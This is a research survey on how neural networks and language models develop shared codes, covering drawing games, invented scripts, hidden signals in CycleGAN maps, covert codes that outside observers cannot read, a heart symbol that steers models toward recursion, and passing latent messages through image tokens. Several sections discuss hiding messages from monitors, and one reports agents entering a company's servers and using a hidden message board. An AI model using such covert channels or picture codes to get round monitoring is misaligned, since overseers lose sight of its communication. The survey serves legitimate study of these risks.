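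Repetition alone doesn't simplify drawings. When students in Fay and colleagues' experiment repeatedly drew the same concepts for an imagined future partner, the drawings became more complex. *Foundations of representation* (2007), a later series of experiments, also concludes that simplification requires feedback and interaction. It explains simplification as information shifting from the sign to the users' memory of how they have used it. In *Can iterated learning explain the emergence of graphical symbols?*, Garrod found no systematic simplification and no increase in symbolic signs when people merely passed drawings along a chain. This fits the earlier conclusion that imitation doesn't reward being understood.

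Interpreting even an early drawing can require background knowledge. In *Cognitive mechanisms for inferring the meaning of novel signals during symbolisation*, Sulik (2018) describes two people who independently drew the actor Harrison Ford as a man with a hat and a whip. The receiver has to know that Ford played Indiana Jones and guess that this is the relevant fact about him. Two AI systems trained on similar material would share much of this knowledge with each other and with most people.

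Different pairs also come to draw the same object differently. Hawkins and colleagues used a vision network to compare drawings of the same chair. Within a pair, successive drawings became more alike, while drawings by different pairs became slightly less alike. This is evidence of convention, because only the pairs' histories differed. But the changes followed a pattern, since pairs tended to keep the parts that distinguished a chair from the alternatives.

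The networks in Qiu and colleagues' game have the same reason to simplify, because every extra step reduces their score. Mihai and Hare's senders had no such penalty and no early period of pictorial drawing, which may be why those trained only for success never produced anything a person could recognize.

### Learning without a shared error signal

In both drawing experiments, the receiver's error passes back through the picture into the sender, so the sender's changes to each line are based on the receiver's inner workings. Two people don't learn this way, and neither would AI systems from two companies. Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris (2025), in *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Writing Systems*, criticize Mihai and Hare's use of this training method and object that Qiu and colleagues' sender had already learned to sketch.

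Five agents learn separately, using only rewards. They first learn to recognize handwritten digits, earning a reward for the right response to each. They then start seeing pictures that other agents have drawn with two curved strokes, which they interpret with the same network they use for real digits. The speaker has a target response and learns by trial and error which drawings produce it.

The kind of drawing that develops depends on whether speakers and listeners have shared or conflicting interests. When speakers were rewarded for tricking listeners into responses that made the listeners lose points, the listeners became harder to fool and the drawings became convincing copies of real digits. When both sides gained from success, the drawings at first looked vaguely like digits but soon became abstract.

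Spiegel and colleagues showed the agents' drawings to a separate network that had learned only from real digits. The network's uncertainty fell soon after communication began, as the drawings became more digit-like, but later rose, even though the agents still understood each other. The abstract signs also kept drifting but still produced the right responses.

This may be the best evidence that networks can develop a visual code. The drawings gave partners useful information but became increasingly ambiguous to a trained network outside the group. Communication kept working as the signs changed, so different signs must have been able to do the same job. The change happened as agents saw fewer real digits and more of each other's drawings, which removed the pressure to make the drawings resemble digits.

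A harder version used small photographs of ten subjects, such as palm trees, dolphins and rockets. Three strokes can't imitate a photograph of a palm tree, and at first the agents' vision classed almost every drawing as a spider. Ten agents therefore learned to choose and interpret drawings by comparing the possible subjects. If f_i(s) is how strongly drawing s resembles subject i, the speaker prefers drawings with a high value of

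f_i(s) / Σ f_j(s)

where the sum covers all the other subjects. Suppose one drawing scores 0.6 for palm tree and 0.9 for spider, and another scores 0.4 and 0.2. The first looks more like a palm tree, but its ratio is only 0.67, whereas the second's is 2. With no other subjects to consider, the speaker would send the second. The listener reasons in reverse and also gives extra weight to subjects that drawings rarely resemble, so it doesn't answer "spider" to everything.

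With this method, the agents learned to communicate most of the subjects after about 300 rounds of training. Each agent used its own vision as a stand-in for the others', which it could not inspect. The method should therefore work best between systems that already represent images similarly, as many separately trained vision models do.

These networks were small and had to communicate the same ten subjects throughout. Mihai and Hare's main collection also had ten, and Qiu and colleagues trained on 30. A general-purpose model has to handle an open-ended range of subjects, and no one rewards it over thousands of rounds for being understood by one partner. The experiments with pretrained models in the next section come closer to that situation.

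### Invented writing systems

Networks can also develop signs for things that have no appearance. In *Dimensions of Dialogue*, Simon (2018) trained two cooperating networks to communicate through small images. The first network in effect received a number from 1 to 100 and drew a character for it. The second had to recover the number from a noisy version of the image. The resulting characters look like unfamiliar scripts, with bold shapes that survive the noise.

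Simon ran the networks six times with the same settings and got six visibly different scripts. This shows that the networks could have assigned characters to numbers in other ways, which is the third condition for a code. Because the numbers are arbitrary, the characters also can't resemble what they stand for, so a person could learn to read them only through practice.

In one version, which comes closer to a visual language, the first network received 20 yes-or-no values, allowing more than a million combinations. When Simon changed one value at a time, some values seemed to control a recognizable part of the character. In one script, the first value appeared as a bar above the letter. If such parts kept their meaning in every combination, a reader could understand characters it had never seen. Simon shows examples but doesn't report a test on combinations left out of training.

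In another version, the first network received embeddings of English words. Of 10,000 words, the second network failed to recover about 200, often confusing related ones such as "Tuesday" and "Monday". Related words had somewhat similar characters, probably because their embeddings were already similar. The networks therefore only had to invent a script for distinctions that the embeddings already contained.

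The reader's vision limits the form an invented sign can take. In *Modeling the Emergence of Letter Shapes*, Hein and Diepold (2024) had a simple sender develop 25 characters, each made of three curves, that would look as different as possible to a frozen vision network. They repeated this with networks trained on natural scenes and faces, networks trained on streets and manufactured objects, and untrained networks.

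Both collections of photographs contained many vertical and horizontal edges. Characters made for the trained networks also had more vertical and horizontal strokes than others, particularly vertical ones, while those made for the untrained network had about equally many strokes in every direction. The distribution of stroke directions in the characters correlated with that of edges in the photographs at 0.92 for natural images and 0.68 for manufactured ones. The correlation with human writing systems was 0.44, which was not statistically significant with only 12 directions to compare.

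Two AI systems might therefore invent characters in a similar style because they learned from similar photographs. But neither system could infer what a character meant from a shared preference for vertical strokes.

### Detail hidden in ordinary-looking maps

CycleGAN, the horse-and-zebra translator from the previous section, wasn't designed to make its two networks communicate. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a pair of these networks on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

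Training makes two demands. The maps must look like real maps to a further network that tries to tell them apart, and likewise for the photographs. A picture must also survive the round trip. If F turns a photograph x into a map, and G turns a map y into a photograph, the second demand is to minimize

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The purpose was to make the translation meaningful, so that a building in the photograph would become a building on the map. But Chu and colleagues noticed that the reconstructed photographs were more detailed than the maps seemed to allow. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the roof looked solid grey on the map.

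This happens because a photograph contains more information than a map can visibly show. Suppose four photographs differ only in the colour of a roof, all four colours are equally likely, and maps show every roof in the same grey. Identifying the colour takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the visible map carries none of them. G can recover the right photograph every time only if the four maps differ in some other way. The training objective rewards recovery and penalizes maps that look wrong, so the networks can satisfy both requirements by encoding the 2 bits in differences too faint to spoil the map's appearance. *CycleGAN with Better Cycles* (2024) criticizes the objective for assuming that translation loses no information, even when some loss is necessary. For instance, an outline drawing of a boot should not preserve the boot's colour.

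Chu and colleagues confirmed that the map contained the detail. When they increased the local contrast, areas that had looked blank showed a fine pattern that real maps lacked. Random changes to the map of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstructed photograph almost as badly as far larger changes did. Ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction.

Parts of the hidden signal could be combined, within limits. The researchers edited a tree into a photograph of a field in two different places and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. Adding one of the changes to a completely different map didn't reliably produce a tree, so the change wasn't a general sign for "tree".

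Both networks adapted during training. Smaller and smaller changes to a map became enough to make G produce a particular photograph, which suggests that G was becoming more sensitive to the faint signals F could send. Such hidden signals may also help explain why different starting pictures led to different end states when Vats and colleagues ran CycleGAN in a loop, since the signals could preserve details that the visible picture had lost.

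The maps clearly contain information that a partner network can use but people don't see. It is less certain whether this is a convention, because Chu and colleagues didn't test whether a separately trained G could read F's maps. Success would mean that the signal depends on features such networks detect anyway, while failure would mean that the original pair had developed a private code although no one had asked them to communicate.

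CycleGAN and the dog-like drawings of celebrities both show that a picture can look like what people expect while giving a partner network different information. The same may be true of Mihai and Hare's more legible drawings. The partner network used them to pick the exact photograph 93 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for people, so the networks were probably using details of the lines that people saw but couldn't interpret.

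## Conventions among pretrained models

The networks in the drawing games had to invent signs because they had no common language. Large pretrained models already share English and familiar imagery, so they have plenty of material for a code but little need to invent one. Most experiments on whether these models form new conventions have them exchange text, often about pictures, so the results are only indirect evidence about image codes. In one experiment from October 2026, the models exchanged pictures.

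### Success without shorthand

People who keep describing the same odd shape to each other soon settle on a short name for it. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested whether pairs of GPT-5 agents do the same. Both partners see a board of 20 tangram pieces, which are abstract geometric shapes. One describes a highlighted piece and the other has to find it. They swap roles after each right answer. Pieces recur, so a pair can reuse a name such as "the batman".

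Human pairs who had played the same game needed 3.9 conversational turns per right answer in their first 20 rounds, but averaged 2.6 over the whole session. Late in a session, their descriptions had about 30 per cent as many content words as at the start. The GPT-5 pairs took about 2.0 turns throughout, and their late descriptions still had about 90 per cent as many content words as their early ones. They found the right piece 95 per cent of the time by describing each one at length, for example as a "three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle".

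The partners' wording overlapped heavily, which could look like a convention. To check, Wang and colleagues built artificial pairs by matching one agent's description of a piece with a description of the same piece from a different game, so the two agents had never described it to each other. Shared phrases turned up in 98 per cent of cases for both real and artificial pairs, so the overlap came from the model, not from the partnership. Among people, the overlap almost disappeared in the artificial pairs.

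The measure was poorly suited to detecting anything subtler. The agents averaged 59 tokens per turn, compared with 7 for people, and two descriptions that long will nearly always share a phrase. The descriptions may have been long mainly because nothing in the game discouraged length. Each piece also came up only 1.7 times per game on average, because a game stopped if an agent broke the rules.

### Rewarding success and brevity

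Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, added that cost. They trained a speaker model, mainly versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, in simulated games:

1. The speaker sees four images and the earlier rounds of the game, and writes four alternative descriptions of the target.
2. A listener model guesses the target from each description.
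3. The researchers find the shortest description that worked. They train the speaker to prefer it to every longer description and every one that failed.

Suppose two of the four photographs show kites. The listener can identify the right one from "a man flying a red kite on a crowded beach" or "red kite", but not from "kite". Rewarding success alone scores the first two descriptions equally, and rewarding brevity alone favours "kite". Favouring "red kite" requires rewarding both.

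The trained speaker then played with people, describing each image to them five times. Over the course of a game with photographs, its messages became 41 per cent shorter and the listeners' success rose by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. The speaker reused some words from its earlier descriptions and dropped the rest, as human partners do.

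Both rewards were necessary. A speaker trained only for success wrote messages that grew 7 per cent longer over a game. With a speaker trained only for brevity, a GPT-5-mini listener did little better than chance. *When LLMs Develop Languages* uses a similar combination of success and brevity to create compact notations for reasoning. Agents propose notations and keep the ones that lead to correct answers with fewer tokens, whether or not a person could read them.

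Vaduguru and colleagues' shorthand remained English, and people could follow it. Rewarding messages for being brief and understood therefore produces conventions, but not necessarily obscure ones. The listener's abilities probably matter, because English words are the easiest to shorten when the listener can already process English.

### GlossoGen

Some recent models have moved much further from English. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) built a platform for studying how language changes among AI agents. Simon Kirby, one of the project's leaders, showed in earlier work that learners need to communicate for their languages to stay informative.

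In the main scenario, a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru has fallen ill on Earth. One agent is with the patient but knows no Veyru medicine, so it has to describe the symptoms to another agent, a doctor who knows how to treat them but can't see the patient. The doctor sends back instructions, the first agent reports how the patient responds, and the Veyru gets worse if they take too long. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post by three of the researchers, says that agents also developed a language in a second scenario, a game of spotting differences.

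*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes agents that began in plain English. Over repeated rounds, one instruction shrank from a full sentence to "@D8fB", and the agent receiving it still acted on it correctly. Nobody had told the agents to use a code, and they had no reason to hide anything.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that the resulting languages are compositional, with each part of a message contributing separately to its meaning. The languages are also morphologically productive, so agents can build new words from familiar pieces. An English speaker can similarly work out what "unfollowable" means without having seen it before.

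New languages appeared only when the agents were under pressure to communicate efficiently, ran on the strongest models, and had a "postmortem" after each round in which they could discuss what had happened and agree on conventions. The need for efficiency pressure agrees with Vaduguru and colleagues' result. In Skyrms's urn game, conventions build up from many small, unplanned successes, whereas the GlossoGen agents could do something closer to drafting a codebook together.

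Learning an existing language was easier than starting one. New agents learned a language by seeing it in use, and weaker models could learn one that they couldn't have invented. This is evidence that the languages rest on convention, because if new agents have to learn what "@D8fB" means, its meaning can't simply be built into the models. The weaker models' success also shows that a language could spread well beyond the few systems able to create it.

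Reports from less controlled settings are harder to interpret. Schmidt Sciences describes a team of OpenAI agents that got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test and developed shorthands on a hidden message board. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes simulations run by the company Emergence, in which agents coined phrases such as "clean null", for a verified absence of a signal. In some of the simulated worlds, researchers couldn't understand about half the messages, but the figures come from the company's own report, and the other agents may not have understood those messages either.

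In *Searching for Structure*, pairs of language models played a referential game with artificial languages that initially had no internal structure. The languages acquired some structure through use, and the models could communicate with them. Passing a language to new generations of learners made it easier to learn but sometimes left it with a degenerate vocabulary. Even with pretrained models, making a language easier to learn can therefore make it less informative.

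### Agreement across a population

A convention can also spread through a group without discussion. In a naming game, two agents drawn at random from a population each choose a name from the same list, and earn a reward if their choices match. *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* (City St George's, 2025) reports a study of this game with populations of 24 to 200 agents, using three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Although the agents interacted only in pairs, the whole population came to use the same name.

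Populations could also favour one name more than their individual members did, because small tendencies built up as agents interacted. Once a population had settled on a name, a small group of agents committed to another could switch the whole population to it. Studying a single model alone therefore may not reveal which convention a group will adopt.

The agreed name is a convention but not a code. Like a recurring motif, it carries no information, because everyone uses it all the time. To form a code, the population would have to agree on different names for different things, which means solving several of these games at once without using the same name twice.

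### Coded descriptions of flags

Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Llama 4 Maverick, looking for codes that outsiders can't read. A sender and a receiver see the same ten images in different orders, and the sender describes one in text for the receiver to identify. The images were flags, ordinary photographs, or computer-generated scenes of simple solids. Each reported score is an average over 300 rounds with new sets of images, and a random guess would be right 10 per cent of the time.

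In the covert version, the researchers asked the sender to devise a code that its partner could understand but an observer could not. Some receivers got the sender's codebook, while others devised their own for the same ten images without seeing it. The observer had no codebook and read the message as ordinary language. The table shows how often each found the right image when GPT-4o was the sender.

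| Images and reader | Has the sender's codebook | Devises its own codebook | Told nothing about a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags, GPT-4o | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| Flags, Qwen | 94% | 43% | 27% |
| Photographs, GPT-4o | 97% | 60% | 48% |
| Photographs, Qwen | 85% | 15% | 13% |
| Simple solids, GPT-4o | 85% | 56% | 25% |
| Simple solids, Qwen | 70% | 20% | 18% |

Carmeli and colleagues conclude that similar models can independently develop covert codes that outsiders can't interpret. The flag experiment is weak support for this. GPT-4o, without being given the code, was right more than five times as often as chance, so the messages still resembled ordinary words. One message described a light-blue flag with yellow ovals in the middle as "Plo Rond Cen", in which "Rond" suggests "round" and "Cen" suggests "centre". Fifteen people who didn't know the code picked the right flag 31 per cent of the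 time.

Devising a codebook helped both models by similar amounts. It raised scores on flags over those of the uninformed reader by 18 percentage points for GPT-4o and 16 for Qwen. Most of the gap between GPT-4o's 71 per cent and Qwen's 43 per cent was therefore already present among the uninformed readers. GPT-4o may simply have been better at the task, since it also clearly beat Qwen when the flags were described in plain English.

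The scenes of simple solids give better evidence. On these scenes, devising a codebook raised GPT-4o's score by 31 points but Qwen's by only 2, even though Qwen could use the sender's codebook reasonably well when given it. Two copies of GPT-4o probably came up with similar symbols for the same scenes. Similarly, Mahaut and colleagues' cluster labels worked far better between copies of one network than between different networks.

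The copies succeeded because they separately invented similar codes, which is common invention in one sense. The receiver finished its codebook before any message arrived, and each round used new images, so the pair had no history on which to build a convention. The partners that scored 98 per cent did share a code, but because the receiver had been given the dictionary for it.

Some of the other gaps are misleading. When Pixtral sent coded descriptions of photographs to another copy of itself, a receiver with its own codebook scored 71 per cent and an uninformed one 12 per cent. This gap is weak evidence of a secret code, because Pixtral also scored only 12 to 17 per cent when the descriptions were in plain English. Listing the images' features in a codebook seems to have helped it do the task at all.

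Models also coined words without being asked for a code. When GPT-4o had to describe an image in a single word of ordinary language, it made up 46 per cent of its words for flags and 64 per cent of those for scenes of solids. When allowed three words, it coined none. Some of the invented words, such as "Surfdog", were easy to interpret, but others, such as "blorple", were not.

When the researchers asked for an efficient language instead of a secret one, GPT-4o sometimes defined one new word using others. A "zorp" was a matte cylinder, a "plok" was a small cube, and a "snarp" was a zorp close to a plok. Such definitions gave the codebook reusable parts, though only a partner who had read the definitions could benefit from them. With about ten characters per description, receivers who knew the efficient language identified 89 per cent of flags, compared with 79 per cent for plain English.

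### Drawings and symbols as messages

Pretrained models have played drawing games informally. Willison (2024) describes a version of Pictionary by Paul Calcraft in which models take turns drawing by writing code for the shapes, while the others guess. In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026), a vision-language model guides an image generator towards a target picture, but it gives its instructions in text.

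*A Heart Means Recursion* (Tartaglini, Wu et al., 2026) comes closest to directly testing a visual code. The study paired each of three models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with itself. The sender used a picture to convey either an abstract concept, such as art as opposed to science, history or philosophy, or a three-sentence story. The receiver saw only the picture and chose from four options. If it chose wrongly, the sender could try a new picture, for up to five turns.

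Senders could make pictures either by writing code that drew freely on a blank canvas, without text, or by using a library of 288 symbols (24 shapes in 12 colours). For a story, they could combine up to five symbols.

| Type of picture | Understood on the first turn | Never understood in five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Free drawing | 91.2% | 2.2% |
| Symbols from the library | 47.8% | 30.7% |

The free drawings worked mostly because they were good pictures. One, for example, showed a knight taking a thorn out of a dragon's paw. Seven people interpreting the drawings identified about 79 to 91 per cent of the concepts and all of the stories. The drawings therefore fail the second condition for a code, which is that outsiders should learn less from the messages than partners do.

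Tartaglini and colleagues took games in which the first picture failed and a later one succeeded, and showed both pictures to the same seven people. The participants' accuracy fell from 57 per cent for the first picture to 40 per cent for the last when the subject was a concept, and from 78 to 56 per cent when it was a story. The researchers suggest that senders start with symbols that people understand and move towards more opaque ones that suit the receiving model.

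Luck could produce the same pattern. If each turn is a single guess among four options, a receiver that ignored the pictures would still be right at least once in five turns with probability

1 − (3/4)⁵ ≈ 0.76

Receivers of symbols eventually succeeded in only 69 per cent of games. Their first guesses were well above chance, but when the first guess failed, they succeeded later in only about 41 per cent of games. Random guessing over four more turns would succeed in 68 per cent. A sender might use its clearest symbols first, fall back on worse ones, and eventually succeed by accident. People would then find the last picture harder to read even though no private meaning had developed. To rule this out, researchers could show the successful picture to a fresh copy of the receiver and check whether the copy also guesses correctly.

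### A heart for recursion

Another part of the study found signals that people do misread. Tartaglini and colleagues asked the models to solve a standard programming problem that can be solved with recursion, where a function calls itself, or iteration, where it runs a loop. Without a picture, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 always chose iteration. When the researchers added a picture of a red heart and told the models to look at it while choosing, both always chose recursion.

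The effect depended on the picture itself. A caption such as "an image of a yellow heart", used in place of the symbol, often had little or no effect. Across the whole library, the correlation between a symbol's effect and its caption's effect was between −0.05 and 0.31, depending on the model. Random noise and photographs of animals didn't push any of the three models towards recursion. If anything, most people associated hearts with iteration.

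A copy of Claude could therefore, in principle, use a heart to tell another copy to write a recursive function. In practice, when Claude Opus 4.7 had to steer a copy of itself towards recursion, it mostly sent spirals, infinity signs and arrows instead, which seem more natural to people but worked less well. Senders could try up to 20 pictures and saw the receiver's response to each. Claude needed 5.2 turns on average, compared with 1.3 for Gemini and 14.0 for GPT-5.4.

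Those searches differ from agreeing on a convention because the heart already had its effect before the game began, and the sender only had to find a symbol that worked. There is no evidence that the pair could have made a square mean recursion just as well. The heart is more like the faint features that Ilyas and colleagues studied, because the response comes from earlier training, although a person can easily see the heart.

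Responses also varied between models. Tartaglini and colleagues compared the effects of all 288 symbols across six models, and in 13 of the 15 pairs the correlation was no stronger than 0.16. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemma 4, both from Google, at 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.4 at 0.35. Averaging over colours raised these correlations to 0.75 and 0.67, so some models share associations with shapes. The researchers consider deliberate visual collusion unlikely for now, because models share few of these associations and senders have trouble identifying their own associations.

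### From text to images

The text experiments show that strong models can create a code that people can't read. Several of the conditions that led to it would be harder to meet with pictures.

Two models exchanging text can save effort by shortening their messages, because every word takes computation. But an image generator usually does about as much work to draw three stripes as to draw a harbour, and a picture of a given size generally takes the receiving model the same number of tokens whatever it shows. Simplifying a picture therefore saves nothing unless the task penalizes detail, as Qiu and colleagues' game did by penalizing extra strokes. Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker wrote longer messages when only success counted, and a sender of pictures might likewise add detail. Drawing by writing code is an exception, because simpler drawings take less code.

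Pictures from an image generator are also less exact than text. A model can reproduce "@D8fB" perfectly, but the same prompt can produce a different picture each time. Suppose a sender uses four equally likely signs, and the generator draws one of the other three by mistake 10 per cent of the time. Each picture then carries about 1.37 bits instead of 2. Bold, very different signs would reduce such mistakes, as they did for Simon's invented characters, and drawing with code mostly avoids them.

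The greatest obstacle is that systems able to exchange pictures can usually also exchange text. In Tartaglini and colleagues' experiment, the written word "recursion" steered every model every time, with no search for the right symbol. Two systems that can write to each other have little reason to develop a picture code for ordinary work. The GlossoGen agents also needed a stage for discussing conventions, and that discussion would be very difficult in pictures alone.

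This leaves situations in which text is unavailable, restricted or monitored. Agents that could talk beforehand might agree in words that three blue stripes mean a ship, then send only the stripes. That would be much easier than inventing a code through pictures. Carmeli and colleagues' receivers did very well with codebooks for flags and photographs, and a GlossoGen newcomer could learn a language just by seeing it used. But anyone with a record of the earlier conversation could decode the stripes too.

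## Sending messages through a model's visual input

A sender using a codebook agreed in advance still has to draw the stripes. But the language model inside a vision-language model receives only lists of numbers, which the vision encoder computes from the picture. A system with access to the receiver's internals can therefore skip the drawing and supply those numbers directly.

### How a picture becomes image tokens

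Image tokens are the lists of numbers that represent a picture in a language model's input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describe how Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, produces them:

1. The vision encoder takes a picture of 896 × 896 pixels and divides it into a grid of 64 × 64 patches, which makes 4,096.
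2. It computes an embedding for each patch.
3. The model averages neighbouring embeddings, which leaves 256.
4. A learned projection converts each of these into a list of 2,560 numbers, the same length as the embedding of a word.
5. The model places the 256 lists in the prompt alongside the embeddings of the words.

Other models convert pictures into tokens differently. In Qwen3-VL, a small network merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists limits from 70 to 1,120 tokens per picture.

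A written message enters a language model as embeddings from a fixed table with one row for each vocabulary item, but an image token can take any values. *LatentLens* (2026) recounts earlier findings that image tokens rarely resemble any word's embedding when they enter the language model. The model can still use them, and it has no built-in check that they came from a picture.

### Vision Wormhole, step by step

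Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Wormhole*, used this opening to pass messages between different models. Each model gets a codec, which consists of an encoder for sending and a decoder for receiving. The models themselves stay frozen. A message travels in six steps:

1. The sender reads its prompt and arrives at a hidden state, the list of numbers from which it would normally choose its next word. Instead of choosing a word, it rescales the list to the size of a typical word embedding and takes it as its next input. Repeating this produces a long series of hidden states.
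2. The sender's encoder compresses the series into a message of 1,026 tokens with 512 numbers each. The message has this size whatever its content and whichever model sent it.
3. An affine map, which multiplies each token by a matrix and adds a fixed list of numbers, converts the message into a reference space common to all the models.
4. A second affine map converts it from the reference space into the form that the receiver's decoder expects.
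5. The decoder turns the message into a set of changes to the receiver's image tokens, and a single number that sets their strength.
6. The system adds these changes to the image tokens of a fixed dummy picture, and the receiver processes the result as if it had seen a picture.

The last step is the central equation:

X = X̄ + g × Resample(Δ; L)

- X is the set of image tokens that the receiver processes.
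- X̄ is the set of image tokens that the dummy picture produces on its own.
- Δ is the decoder's output, 256 lists of numbers, each as long as one of the receiver's embeddings.
- L is the number of image tokens the receiver uses for a picture.
- Resample stretches or shrinks Δ to L lists by interpolating between neighbours, since models differ in how many image tokens they use.
- g is the strength, or gate, a number between 0 and 1.

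For example, if one number in the dummy picture's tokens is 0.2, the decoder's change to it is 0.5 and the gate is 0.6, the receiver gets 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. With a gate of 0, the receiver would get the dummy picture unchanged. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen's decoder random noise, the gate averaged 0.02, compared with 0.66 for messages made from real captions.

A message sent through a model's visual input can hold a lot of information. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of methods for exchanging internal states, puts the limit for one text token at about 15 to 17 bits and the raw capacity of one hidden state at more than 40,000 bits. But raw capacity measures only storage, and much of it may go unused here. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (Wu and Zhu, 2026) reports shrinking Vision Wormhole messages 128-fold with little change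 in average accuracy.

### Training the codecs and connecting them

Each codec learns by self-distillation, in which a model provides the training targets for its own codec. The training material is a collection of 3,000 short passages, called anchor texts, about common sense, programming and mathematics. The model first reads an anchor text as ordinary words, and the researchers record its hidden state at the end of the prompt and the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. Then the same model gets the text only through altered image tokens. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so that the second reading has the same effect as the first:

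loss = ‖h_vis − h_text‖² + 0.25 × KL(p_text ‖ p_vis) + 0.1 × (r_Δ − r_X̄)²

h_text and p_text are the hidden state and next-word probabilities after the model processes the words, and h_vis and p_vis are the same quantities after it processes the image tokens. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is 0 when they are identical. The last term keeps the decoder's changes in proportion to the dummy picture's tokens by comparing their typical sizes, r_Δ and r_X̄.

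No other model takes part in this training, so each codec ends up with its own message format. To connect them, Liu and colleagues gave every model the same 300 anchor texts and compared the resulting messages. For model i and a reference model r, they chose the matrix W and the list b that minimize

Σ ‖U_i(m) W + b − U_r(m)‖² + λ‖W‖²

where U_i(m) is model i's message for text m and the sum runs over all the texts. The second term, weighted by a small number λ, discourages large values in W that fit only accidents of the sample. They fitted the return map the same way, with the two models' messages exchanged. A map this simple can work only if the two models' messages already have a similar structure, which the likeness between their embeddings makes plausible.

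The usual alternative is to train a separate bridge for each pair of sender and receiver. Connecting N models this way takes N(N − 1) bridges, because each direction needs its own. Vision Wormhole needs N codecs and 2(N − 1) maps, two for each model except the reference model.

| Models | Pairwise bridges | Vision Wormhole |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 codecs and 2 maps |
| 4 | 12 | 4 codecs and 6 maps |
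| 10 | 90 | 10 codecs and 18 maps |

Using codecs and maps instead of bridges saves nothing when there are only two models. Adding a fifth model to a group of four would take eight more bridges, or one more codec and two maps. The maps also take little compute, because a direct calculation gives the best W and b without further training.

### Results against text exchange

Liu and colleagues tested six teams built from four small models of different families: Qwen3-VL-2B, Gemma-3-4B, SmolVLM2-2.2B and LFM2.5-VL-1.6B. Five teams used two of the models each, and one used all four. In every team, a planner, a critic and a refiner worked on a problem in turn, and a fourth agent wrote the answer. In the baseline, the same teams exchanged written messages, with the same models in the same roles. Both versions had the same questions and length limits.

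Vision Wormhole was on average 6.0 percentage points more accurate than text exchange, and 1.69 times as fast, across nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming. Average accuracy rose for five of the six teams. Of the 54 combinations of team and benchmark, 47 ran faster and 36 were both faster and more accurate. Accuracy rose most on the two programming benchmarks, by 13.3 and 11.1 points.

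Results for individual teams varied widely around this average. The table shows two teams' average accuracy over the nine benchmarks. It includes a version in which the sender wrote its message in words and the receiver got a picture of the writing.

| Team | Text | Vision Wormhole | Picture of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Qwen | 52.7% | 54.5% | 39.1% |
| SmolVLM2 and Qwen | 45.2% | 52.1% | 34.2% |

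The gain for Gemma and Qwen depends on two mathematics competitions with only 30 questions each, where the team solved seven more problems in total. On the other seven benchmarks, the team's average fell from 62.1 to 61.0 per cent. SmolVLM2 and Qwen gained about 6.5 points on those seven benchmarks, possibly because SmolVLM2 writes poor messages and Qwen benefits from not having to read them.

Pictures of text did worst in both teams, so using the visual input is not an advantage in itself. But this kind of message does seem to work better through the visual input than through the text positions. When Liu and colleagues trained a similar codec to alter the embeddings of blank spaces in Qwen's text input, accuracy on school mathematics was 60.2 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent through the image tokens. Qwen had already learned to use continuous values in the image positions. With some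 adjustment, text-only models can also learn to read such messages. In *Latent-Lens* (unrelated to the similarly named *LatentLens*), Shahdloo and Sardari (2026) trained a small add-on that let a text-only model use a vision model's hidden states. On questions about simple computer-generated scenes, the text-only model scored 81.0 per cent with the add-on, compared with 58.3 per cent when the vision model described the scene in text.

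### Does the receiver use the content?

A message can improve a team's score even if the receiver ignores its content. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) tested for this in other systems that exchange internal states. They replaced each message with one the sender had produced for a different question. In one test, adding messages raised a Qwen model's score on mathematics problems by 15 points. Messages about the wrong question still raised it by 8.3 points, so only 6.7 points came from the content.

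Liu and colleagues made a similar swap but measured its effect on next-word predictions instead of benchmark scores. They compared the receiver's predictions after a message with its predictions after reading the text itself. When Gemma sent messages to Qwen, the gap was 0.23 with the right message and 0.51 with a message about another text. When Qwen sent messages to Gemma, the gaps were 1.86 and 6.34. Both receivers therefore used the content, but Gemma reproduced the effect of the text much less faithfully than Qwen did.

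In a memory test, one copy of Gemma read a set of question-and-answer pairs, and another had to choose the answer to one of the questions using either a written note of at most 256 tokens or a Vision Wormhole message. With two pairs, the second copy chose correctly 91 per cent of the time from the note and 64 per cent from the message, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With 65 pairs, its accuracy fell to 3 per cent with the note and 27 per cent with the message. A short note can't hold 65 answers, but the message seems to preserve an imprecise record of many of them. The message is a poor substitute for text when exact details matter and a note has room for them.

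### A shared visual vocabulary

Vision Wormhole messages are continuous, so the models share no list of signs. A codebook, which is a fixed, numbered set of embeddings, provides such a list. The vision encoder must represent each part of a picture by an entry from this set.

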